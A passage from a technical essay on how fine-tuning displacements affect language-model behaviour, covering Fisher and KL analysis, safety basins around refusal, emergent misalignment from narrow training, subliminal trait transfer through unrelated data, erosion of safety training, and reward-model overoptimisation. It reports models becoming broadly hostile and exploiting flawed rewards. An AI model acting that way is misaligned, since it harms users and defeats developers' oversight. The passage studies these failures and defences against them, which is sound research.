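$C$ has to cover the most damaging direction at every point in the region. This makes it very large in a deep network, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. If the change passes through 32 layers that can each stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5, $C$ has to allow for stretching by a factor of about 430,000. A typical change is far smaller because real signals seldom point in the most-stretched direction in every layer, but the guarantee has to hold even for signals that do.

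Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, avoid multiplying through the layers by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and averaging the model's score over many draws of the noise. For any test scored between 0 and 1, this average can't change faster than $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ per unit of weight distance, whatever the architecture. For Qwen2.5-7B, they find an average score of at least 0.9 for refusing harmful requests at $\sigma = 0.003$. The maximum rate of change is then 133, so the guaranteed minimum score falls to zero at a weight distance of about 0.007.

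A tighter version of the theorem guarantees an average score of at least

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls to 50% at a displacement of 0.0038 and to 2% at 0.01, the hard limit in the previous section for 1,000 clipped steps of plain gradient descent. The displacements calculated there for Adam ran from 26 to 837.

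The noise has a length of about 250 in a model with 7 billion weights, so a random displacement of that length typically leaves refusals mostly intact. The guarantee for all directions, however, becomes weak before the displacement reaches 0.01. Some of that gap may exist because the theorem is more conservative than necessary, but much of it reflects a real difference between random and harmful directions.

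### From weight distance to KL

For small displacements, the Fisher matrix gives each direction its own sensitivity in place of a single constant. Take one prompt, and let $p_i(\theta)$ be the probability of token $i$. Forward KL is

$$\mathrm{KL} = -\sum_i p_i(\theta_0)\,\bigl[\ln p_i(\theta_0+\delta) - \ln p_i(\theta_0)\bigr].$$

Expand the bracket to second order in $\delta$. The first-order terms cancel, because $\sum_i p_i\nabla\ln p_i = \sum_i\nabla p_i$, and the probabilities always add up to 1. For the second-order terms,

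$$\sum_i p_i\nabla^2\ln p_i = \sum_i\nabla^2 p_i - \sum_i p_i\,\nabla\ln p_i\,(\nabla\ln p_i)^\top,$$

and the first sum on the right is zero for the same reason. That leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla\ln p_i\,(\nabla\ln p_i)^\top.$$

Reverse KL has the same approximation. For a set of prompts, $F$ is the average of their individual matrices.

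Moving the weights a distance $r$ along an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\mu r^2$ nats. For $r = 0.1$, this is 2 nats if the eigenvalue is 400 and 0.0000005 nats if it is 0.0001. By this measure, the first displacement changes the outputs four million times as much as the second, although both are the same length.

### Training moves along the sensitive directions first

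If training moved the weights at random, the steep directions would rarely matter. Consider a hypothetical model with a million weights, in which one direction has eigenvalue 400 and all the others have 0.0001. A random displacement of length 0.1 has very little of its length in the steep direction, and the average KL is 0.0000025 nats.

Unlike a random change, a gradient descent step favours directions to which the model's outputs on the training data are sensitive, because the gradient of the training loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of those outputs. In the least-squares account, the weights start moving along a direction of curvature $s$ and gap $g$ at speed $sg$. For next-token loss on a nearly linear model, the Fisher matrix on the training prompts serves as that curvature. If every gap in the million-weight example is the same, the first steps are almost entirely along the steep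 direction. When the displacement reaches 0.1, the KL is close to 2 nats, 800,000 times the figure for a random change.

When a linear model is trained on a single example, gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient of that example's output, which is the shortest way to change the output by a given amount. A short distance from $\theta_0$ may therefore mean only that the run changed the outputs efficiently.

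Adam equalises the speeds of different weights, but it doesn't remove this effect. Its first step moves each weight by about $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, this step produces about 80% of the largest output change possible for a step of its length. With random signs, the typical change would be $\sqrt d$ times smaller than that maximum, where $d$ is the number of weights, or about 84,000 times smaller for 7 billion weights.

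### Where the Fisher approximation breaks down

All this suggests replacing plain weight distance with Fisher-weighted distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top F\delta}$, but that measure explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the small network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied. They saw no forgetting after some large weight changes, and they saw forgetting after some small ones.

One reason could be that the approximation holds only near $\theta_0$. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the log-odds of "yes" rise by 10, the Fisher formula gives 12.5 nats, but the true forward KL is 4.3. The formula can also underestimate the KL. If an answer starts at 0.1% and its log-odds rise by 7, its probability reaches 52%. The formula gives 0.024 nats, one thirtieth of the true 0.73. An answer that the model almost never gives contributes almost nothing to $F$, so $F$ is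 least reliable when a rare answer becomes common.

The choice of prompts also matters, because averaging $F$ over them can hide a steep direction that affects only a few. Averaging KL has the same problem. But Shenfeld and colleagues computed $F$ on inputs from the old task, which are the right ones for measuring forgetting, so the size of the displacement is a more likely explanation for their result than the choice of prompts.

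Storing the full matrix is also a problem for large models, since 7 billion weights give about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. *Elastic weight consolidation*, the best-known penalty of this type, keeps only the diagonal and so ignores how weights act together. In the model $f(x)=abx$ from the first section, it gives the same penalty to moving $(a,b)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,\,0.9)$, which changes the output by only 1%, as to moving it to $(1.1,\,1.1)$, which changes the output by 21%.

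### Going far without changing anything

The Lipschitz inequality limits output change from above. Nothing limits it from below, and transformers contain an exact demonstration. An attention layer decides how much one token should draw on another by comparing a query vector with a key vector. With layer inputs $h_i$ and $h_j$, the score is

$$\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the two vectors. Multiply the query matrix $W_Q$ by 10 and divide the key matrix $W_K$ by 10, along with any bias terms. Every score stays the same, and so does every output of the model. If the two matrices started with equal norms, the weights have moved by nine times that norm. A factor of 1,000 would take them about a hundred times further.

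(Some newer models normalise queries and keys before comparing them. This particular exchange then no longer matters, but the normalisation removes the scale of each matrix anyway, so multiplying $W_Q$ alone has practically no effect.)

Fine-tuning wouldn't normally rescale the two matrices this way. The loss is constant along the rescaling, so its gradient has no component in that direction, and gradient flow preserves the difference between the matrices' squared norms. Adam and weight decay can move the weights in that direction, but probably not by a factor of 10 in a short run.

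The symmetry also means that two models with identical behaviour can respond very differently to displacements of the same length. After the rescaling, a given change to the smaller key matrix has ten times its previous effect. A Fisher eigenvalue of 4 in that matrix becomes 400, so a displacement of 0.1 in that direction produces a KL divergence of 2 nats instead of 0.02. A weight distance from one model therefore can't serve as a safety limit for another unless it is corrected for scale.

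### How training on one prompt changes another

So far the sensitive directions have been those of the training data. Developers worry more about other prompts, and these move because they share weights with the training prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one gradient step into three factors. If the step trains on prompt $x_u$, the log-probabilities of all tokens on another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

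$$-\eta\;A(x_o)\;K(x_o,x_u)\;\bigl(\pi(x_u) - y_u\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the error on the training prompt, which is the model's probabilities $\pi(x_u)$ minus a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere. The neural tangent kernel $K$ maps that error to the other prompt, and $A$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

The three-token model from the first section gives "yes" 60%, "no" 30% and "unsure" 10%, so training it to answer "no" produces an error of $(0.6, -0.7, 0.1)$. On a second prompt, the model answers "yes" 90% of the time and gives the other two answers 5% each. If the learning rate and kernel together pass on a tenth of the error to this prompt, one step raises "no" to 5.6% there. "Unsure" also rises, to 5.2%, because its logit falls less than the logit for "yes".

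The same effect accumulates over a full training run. Ren and Sutherland found that a network trained on handwritten digits gave unusually high probability to 9 on pictures of a 4, because the two digits look alike and training on each affects the network's predictions for the other.

They then fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers and tracked how likely the models were to give other answers to the same questions. Paraphrases of the training answer became more likely at first and less likely later, as did the answer that human raters had rejected. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. Training answers to other questions kept becoming more likely. The researchers suggest this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts learned for another.

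Training a model to make one answer less likely can also lower the probability of other answers. If three answers have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, one large step against the last (a learning rate of 1 on the scores themselves) changes them to 90%, 8.8% and 1.0%. The middle answer loses almost half its probability although nothing in the training example concerned it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why even preferred answers become less likely in long runs of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while the model's most likely continuation gains probability.

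The equation is more complicated for a response of many tokens, because each token in the training answer contributes to each token in the response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this by applying the equation only to the first token.

The kernel describes how strongly two prompts interact but doesn't explain why unrelated prompts should interact at all. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a mechanism. A model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Varied pretraining data rarely activate two particular features together, which keeps the overlaps small and mostly harmless. Narrow fine-tuning data repeatedly activate the same few features together, and in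 this theory their directions begin to merge.

Suppose the model reads one feature while another is active with strength 5. An overlap of 0.02 between them adds an error of 0.1, and an overlap of 0.3 adds 1.5. If the leading token scores 1 higher than its rival, the larger error can change the answer. The theory assumes an idealised link between individual weights and features, so it is plausible but not established. It explains how a gradual change inside the model could abruptly change an answer on an unrelated task.

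### Random directions, worst directions and training directions

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explored the region around trained weights directly by adding random displacements to four aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and checking whether they still refused 80 harmful requests. The paper scaled each layer's displacement to that layer's norm, which corrects for some of the scale problem described above. The refusal rate stayed at its original level over a considerable distance, then collapsed in what looked like a single step. The paper calls the flat region a safety basin.

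The unperturbed models all looked safe, failing to refuse only 0.2% to 2.5% of 520 harmful requests. Their basins differed considerably in width and depth, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed most of the difference in robustness. Even within one basin, the effect of a weight change depended on the prompt. Small random weight changes that did not affect ordinary refusals sharply reduced the success of jailbreak prompts written for the original model.

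Chen, Wei and colleagues moved models' weights the same distance in several kinds of direction and compared the effects. Along random directions, scores in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety stayed nearly the same until the weights reached the edge of a basin, and larger models had wider basins. The researchers then used gradients to find the most damaging direction for a given distance. Along that direction, every ability collapsed in every model at the smallest distance they tried.

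Directions from actual fine-tuning fell in between. They came from three displacements of Qwen2.5-7B, each rescaled to the lengths used in the random tests.

| Fine-tuning | Effect along its direction |
|---|---|
| Official long-context version of the model | Safety is flat over a wide region, as for random directions |
| One epoch on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | The basin is narrower and steeper than for random directions |
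| Ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers | Safety collapses quickly, while general knowledge, mathematics and programming survive |

This is the most direct evidence that equal distances can have unequal effects. The last row also shows that the same displacement can be close to the worst case for one behaviour and no worse than random for others.

Chen, Wei and colleagues conjecture that random noise does at least as much damage as benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. They call fine-tuning benign only when its data is similar to the original training data. Training on new data improves the model only at the new task, and their own Alpaca run, which they don't count as benign, did more damage than noise of the same length. So developers with new data, who are the ones who need the conjecture, can't rely on it.

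They have better evidence that wide basins help reduce forgetting. When they added noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter model throughout pretraining, its basin widened, and it forgot less when they fine-tuned it. Rofin and colleagues also found that models with lower sharpness forget less.

The flatness of the basins depends partly on the scoring. The floor is flat when tests mark each answer right or wrong, but the same landscape is smooth and curved when measured by likelihoods. The researchers argue that thresholds aren't the whole explanation, because models inside a basin often worded their solutions differently and still reached the right answer. But this also means that the outputs had changed inside the basin without affecting the test scores.

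The width is also uncertain. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude from one test that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusals unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight, about two thirds of the typical weight size estimated for this model in the previous section. Peng and colleagues, however, report that models break completely once a perturbation exceeds half their norm. The two papers scale their noise differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

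### Where the forgetting sits

If some weight changes do far more damage than others, we should be able to find the weights responsible. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) did this by freezing one group of weights at a time during training and measuring how much this reduced forgetting. They trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and recorded how much the loss rose on English text and code. Each row of the table compares equal numbers of frozen weights, taken from those with the smallest gradients in each part of the model.

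| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% | shared with output | 12.3% |

The output embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores token $t$ by multiplying its row $w_t$ with the final internal vector $h$. Freezing the low-gradient part of this matrix reduced forgetting by a third to a half without reducing what the models learned about Korean. A sixth model, with 160 million parameters, collapsed completely at its best learning rate and didn't fit the pattern there, but it did at a lower learning rate.

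The explanation combines the loss with the optimiser. When the training text contains token $y$, the gradient for row $w_t$ is

$$\bigl(p_t - \mathbf 1[t=y]\bigr)\,h,$$

where $p_t$ is the token's predicted probability and the second term is 1 if $t$ is the correct token. An English word that never occurs in the Korean data never benefits from that second term. Its gradient is always $p_t h$, which pushes its score down a little at every position. Under plain gradient descent, the push would be negligible at a probability of one in a million. Adam rescales it to a nearly full step. In the lowest-gradient weights, the net movement over 120 steps was 67% to 90% of the total path, so these weights come close to the case in the previous section where every gradient has the same sign.

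These rows also show that the choice of prompts can badly distort a sensitivity measure. The Fisher matrix for a row contains the factor $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is about $10^{-6}$ for an English word with probability one in a million on Korean text, and 0.25 on an English prompt where the same word has a probability of 50%. For internal vectors of similar length, the same change to the row therefore matters about 250,000 times as much on the English prompt. A KL measurement on the new Korean text would barely reflect this change, so it seems that the new-task KL favoured by Shenfeld and colleagues could miss an important source of forgetting here.

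Han and colleagues propose raising $\epsilon$, the small constant in Adam's denominator, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output matrix only. Weights with tiny gradients then almost stop moving. In seven settings with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, usually without reducing learning. Pythia-410M varied a lot between runs and learned 7% less on average over six of them. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a penalty on L2 distance from the original weights, a KL penalty and a constant low learning rate all reduced forgetting, but with each the model learned less Korean. The L2 penalty restricts both useful and harmful movements, while raising $\epsilon$ mainly restricts the harmful ones.

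Which weights cause the forgetting depends on the data, however. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on Alpaca, whose English vocabulary the models had already learned, freezing all the output embeddings removed only 0.3% and 2.7% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 40% and 28%, but the models also learned 4% and 6% less. Most fine-tuning of English-language assistants probably resembles this case more than the Korean one. Its harmful and useful changes are in the same weights, and no simple choice of rows separates them.

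Subtracting the common drift from the rows of absent tokens after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, apparently because the rest of each row's movement had come to compensate for the drift during training. Freezing therefore identifies the weights whose movement leads to forgetting, but correcting those weights after training may not undo it.

### Small changes over a long answer

A weight displacement affects every token of a response, and the KL divergence adds up across tokens. Along a direction with a Fisher eigenvalue of 2 per token, a displacement of 0.1 adds 0.01 nats at each position, or 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

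How much a 10-nat change matters depends on which token choices it affects. Suppose the original model chooses between two equally good synonyms at each of 1,000 positions, and fine-tuning moves every choice from 50:50 to 57:43. That is a change of about 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. Anyone could tell the two models apart by counting words in a single answer, since the favoured synonyms would appear about 570 times instead of about 500, but a reader might notice no difference in content.

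The change could instead fall on the first token, where the model begins either to refuse or to comply. Moving the chance of refusal from 99% to 50% adds 0.64 nats at that position. If nothing else changes, the model now complies half the time, but the average over a 1,000-token response is 0.0006 nats per token, about a sixteenth of the figure for the synonyms.

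## Whether small updates prevent unwanted behaviour

Most of the damage described so far has been the loss of abilities, such as writing French or following instructions. Fine-tuning can also add unwanted behaviour. A developer who keeps the update budget small may hope the weights can't move far enough for the model to learn anything beyond the intended task.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

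Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the dataset as 6,000 examples with no comments or variable names that hint at the flaws. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, about 20% of responses were misaligned. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

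Those two rates come from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the experiment. On the eight questions, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code. It scored 63.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the secure-code model scored 83.0%. It still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code model, so a developer who tested only refusals would have seen almost no difference.

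They also trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, again using the secure-code versions as controls because any fine-tuning can degrade alignment a little. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their controls in both runs, and three more did so in one. Each run took about 40 steps to make a single pass over 5,400 examples, so a small number of steps does not by itself prevent misalignment.

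### Low rank and short distance

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) produced emergent misalignment with far fewer trainable weights. According to Kaczér and colleagues, this and related work induced it consistently in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-one LoRA in only a few layers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank-one LoRA trains 8,192 numbers.

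A rank-one change responds to one direction of the input and writes to one direction of the output, so the result shows that very few directions of change are enough to cause broad misbehaviour. The weights may still have moved far from where they started, because LoRA does not limit distance at any rank.

Low rank does make a given distance more powerful. Suppose the original matrix has independent random entries of typical size 0.02. Its norm is 82, but it stretches no input by more than a factor of about 2.6. A rank-one change with a norm of 2.6, only 3% of the original's, stretches its one direction just as much. A change of the same norm with random entries stretches no input by more than about 0.08. (Trained matrices are not random, and they stretch some directions more than this.)

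### When the smallest change is the broad one

A limit on weight distance could favour broad misbehaviour over narrow misbehaviour. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that a model can become broadly misaligned with a smaller weight change than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain.

A linear model with two weights is enough to show how this could happen. Its output measures the tendency to give bad answers. The first weight multiplies a feature of strength 3 that every request shares, and the second multiplies a feature of strength 1 that occurs only in the fine-tuning domain. Training has to raise the output by 1 in that domain.

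| Solution | Displacement | Length | Change on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Gradient flow moves the weights in a straight line towards the solution that changes them least. Stopping halfway raises the output by 0.5 in the domain and by 0.45 everywhere else. A ridge penalty also scales both changes by the same factor. Both limits therefore weaken the bad behaviour without confining it more to the domain.

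If we add a second training example, from outside the domain and with a target of no change, only the narrow solution fits both examples. At training time 1, the output has risen by 0.63 in the domain and 0.39 outside it. At training time 10, it has risen by 0.96 in the domain and 0.04 outside it. With this extra example, stopping early leaves more of the unwanted change in place, because training takes time to separate the two features.

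### Stopping before the misbehaviour appears

In this toy model without the extra example, the task and the misbehaviour grow together. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found that models trained on insecure code often learned most of their task, writing insecure code, before they became misaligned. They saved checkpoints every few steps and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code control. In the seven runs that ended misaligned, that checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of them.

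DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, reached its last safe checkpoint at step 8 of 40, after learning 93% of the task in one run and 100% in the other. Qwen3-235B had learned 97% and 75% by its last safe checkpoint. Most of the damage came from training after the task was nearly learned, which supports early stopping.

The definition of "safe" is lenient, though. With only 720 short completions per checkpoint, a real difference can fail to reach significance, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes favours those that passed by chance. The method also requires a second model trained on harmless data and a test for the misbehaviour.

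OpenAI's service doesn't provide the intermediate checkpoints Schreiber and Goldstein needed for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and its alignment gap to the secure-code model fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale. They tested only one rate in one run, so a better setting may exist.

Early stopping worked much less well when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became broadly misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint, and in the others the last safe checkpoint came after one to four steps. By then the models had made an average of 39% of their eventual progress on the training loss. This figure is not directly comparable with the 93% for task skill. In four of six cases, stopping early could still prevent a decline in truthfulness while keeping at least 90% of the progress.

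Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to how close the training data is to the misbehaviour they measured. Advice that endangers patients overlaps with questions about harm, while insecure code is only indirectly related to them. This fits the toy model, in which a strong shared feature makes the two changes inseparable. The explanation is incomplete, since truthfulness fell in two of the insecure-code runs when the model had learned 6% of the task or less.

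Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report less hopeful results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. In most of their runs, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including cosine decay, restarts and cyclic rates, and looked for a run that was better aligned than another at the same or lower loss. The largest advantage they found shrank as they sampled more answers, so it was probably noise. They mainly varied the shape of the schedule, so their results don't show whether a much lower rate would help. But financial advice, like medical advice, is close to the behaviour being tested, and the model seems to have become more misaligned the better it learned the task.

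Stopping early may also hide a tendency without removing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B already had much of the change produced by full training, although its ordinary answers had looked safe. With several such prompts, it gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and far above the control's 21% to 27%.

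### Limits on outputs, features and weights

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that act during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four harmful datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security. One defence was a KL penalty on the training data. Another penalised changes in internal representations, measured as the squared L2 distance between the original and fine-tuned models' vectors at every fifth layer. A third steered the model's internal vectors towards malicious behaviour during training, so that training would shift the weights less towards that behaviour. *Inoculation prompting* does something similar with a system prompt that tells the model to be malicious. The last defence mixed 5% of ordinary instruction data into the training set.

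The table averages their results over the four datasets. The last column shows how well the model learned what the data taught, so a high number means the defence did not stop the model from learning the task.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on internal representations | 18.8% | 36.0% |
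| Steering during training | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty, which limits changes in the model's outputs, removed 92% of the broad misbehaviour and 46% of the narrow kind, while limiting changes in representations had no effect. The penalty worked even though it compared the models only on the training data. This is consistent with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that output change on the new task carries information about other tasks.

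The penalty on representations left every measure almost unchanged, and varying its strength between 0.01 and 1, the highest value tested, made little difference. It was probably too weak to restrict anything, so I wouldn't conclude from this that representations are the wrong thing to limit. None of the defences limited weight distance, so there is still no direct comparison with a ridge penalty.

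The KL penalty also impaired learning on some harmless tasks. On three versions of arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning, but 0% or 1% with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language it knew poorly, it did slightly better with the penalty. A limit on output change seems to interfere most when the task contradicts what the model already does.

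The best overall defence was ordinary data, selected because it was much less probable under misaligned models than under the aligned one. As in the toy model, this data restricts where training changes the outputs, without limiting how much the weights change.

The length of training still matters when a defence is in place. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining a small set of internal features prevented misalignment for one epoch, but the misalignment returned with further training. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that a little training without the KL penalty brings the misalignment back.

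### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A careful developer could find something wrong in the harmful datasets, but not in the data used for *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model acquires a trait, such as a love of cats, and then answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A student model trained on these answers also tends to prefer cats when asked about animals.

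Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified case, and a first-order version fits in two lines. Teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss, which moves its weights by $\delta_T$. Now give both models an unrelated input, and let $J$ be the matrix of gradients of the model's outputs on that input at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta_T$. One small gradient step of rate $\eta$ on half the squared difference moves the student by

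$$\delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_S\cdot\delta_T = \eta\,\|J\delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step is either perpendicular to the teacher's step $\delta_T$ or points partly in the same direction. Since $\delta_T$ follows the negative gradient of the teacher's loss, the student's step can't raise that loss, to first order. This holds for any input, including random noise.

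Training the teacher on one subject changes its outputs on unrelated inputs, and a student that learns to imitate those outputs picks up the change in behaviour on the original subject. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls the combination of these two effects a chained cross-task kernel. If the gradients on the two kinds of input are perpendicular, nothing transfers.

The theorem requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise $J$ differs between them, and each to take one small step of plain gradient descent. It gives only the sign of the effect, so a student could still learn a negligible amount.

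Suppose the teacher's weights moved by $(1, 0)$ and there are two unrelated prompts, with gradients $(0.1, 1)$ and $(0.1, -1)$. The teacher's output is 0.1 higher on each. Training on either prompt alone moves the student mostly perpendicular to the teacher's move. Training on both cancels the perpendicular movements, and the student ends exactly at the teacher's weights. The trait lies in a flat direction, with curvature 0.01, so by training time 1 gradient flow has closed only 1% of the gap, while noiseless Adam has closed all of it. In this example, a short run protects against the trait under plain gradient descent but may give almost no protection under Adam.

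Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect persists beyond one training step in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on a digit, it classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

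The gradients of the imitation loss and the digit loss were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the small shared component at each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%, so the whole ability had come from this slight but persistent alignment. They also used a KL penalty to keep the student's extra outputs near their starting values for the first epoch, then faded it out. Accuracy still reached 49%, so temporarily limiting output change mostly delayed the transfer.

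In language models, the shared start matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained Pythia models with 160 million parameters on number sequences from a teacher that favoured one animal. They counted how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Student and teacher | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
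|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order in pretraining | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that transfer requires a shared start. The last row is evidence against that, as is transfer between the Pythia and OLMo families. Part of the signal is evidently in the text itself. When Tang and colleagues drew random numbers with the same frequencies as one teacher's numbers, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The theorem can't explain transfer between models that start far apart, but it fits the much stronger effect between identical ones.

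They also found that plain gradient descent transfers the trait, but only at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. That agrees with the two-weight example. Longer training could increase the transfer while somewhat reducing the student's general language ability.

### Later training can erase what earlier training added

Safety behaviour usually comes from fine-tuning, and later fine-tuning can undo it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) examines two published versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misbehaviour when acting as agents. One was trained only on example answers, while the other was first trained on documents about the principles behind the behaviour, a stage called midtraining.

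Both models then received further SFT on ordinary instructions, with answers in the model's own style and no connection to the trained behaviour. Their scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, recovered from the damage that the safety training had done, so a developer who tracked only capability would have concluded that the later training was an improvement. But the misbehaviour came back. At the worst point, the first model had lost 88% of its improvement over the original, and the midtrained one 39%. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

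The inequality from subliminal learning suggests an explanation, although de la Fuente and Conmy don't test it. If the original Qwen model wrote the ordinary answers, it acts as the teacher, and each small step towards its outputs also points towards its weights, or at least not away from them. The later run could then be bringing the model closer to its pretrained weights as it removes the safety behaviour. A limit on distance from $\theta_0$ would not prevent this, but a limit on distance from the safety-trained weights might.

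The order of training also mattered. Mixing the same kind of answers into the safety training from the start preserved both the model's GPQA score and the trained behaviour. Adding them afterwards restored the score, but the behaviour faded.

### Flawed rewards

In reinforcement learning, unwanted behaviour can come from the reward. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, and a language model trained on them for long enough learns to exploit their errors.

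The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. They used reinforcement learning and also *best-of-n* selection, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the reverse KL from the original model, the gold scores followed

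$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta'\log d).$$

Under these formulas, the best-of-n score falls back to its starting value at four times the KL at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning score does so at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. Stopping anywhere near the peak therefore captures most of the benefit, and training far past it can leave the model worse than when it started.

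Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as the Fisher approximation predicts for weights that drift steadily in one direction. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve the score at any given KL. The researchers compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, which parallels the correspondence between early stopping and ridge regression, except that this penalty applies to outputs instead of weights. They warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

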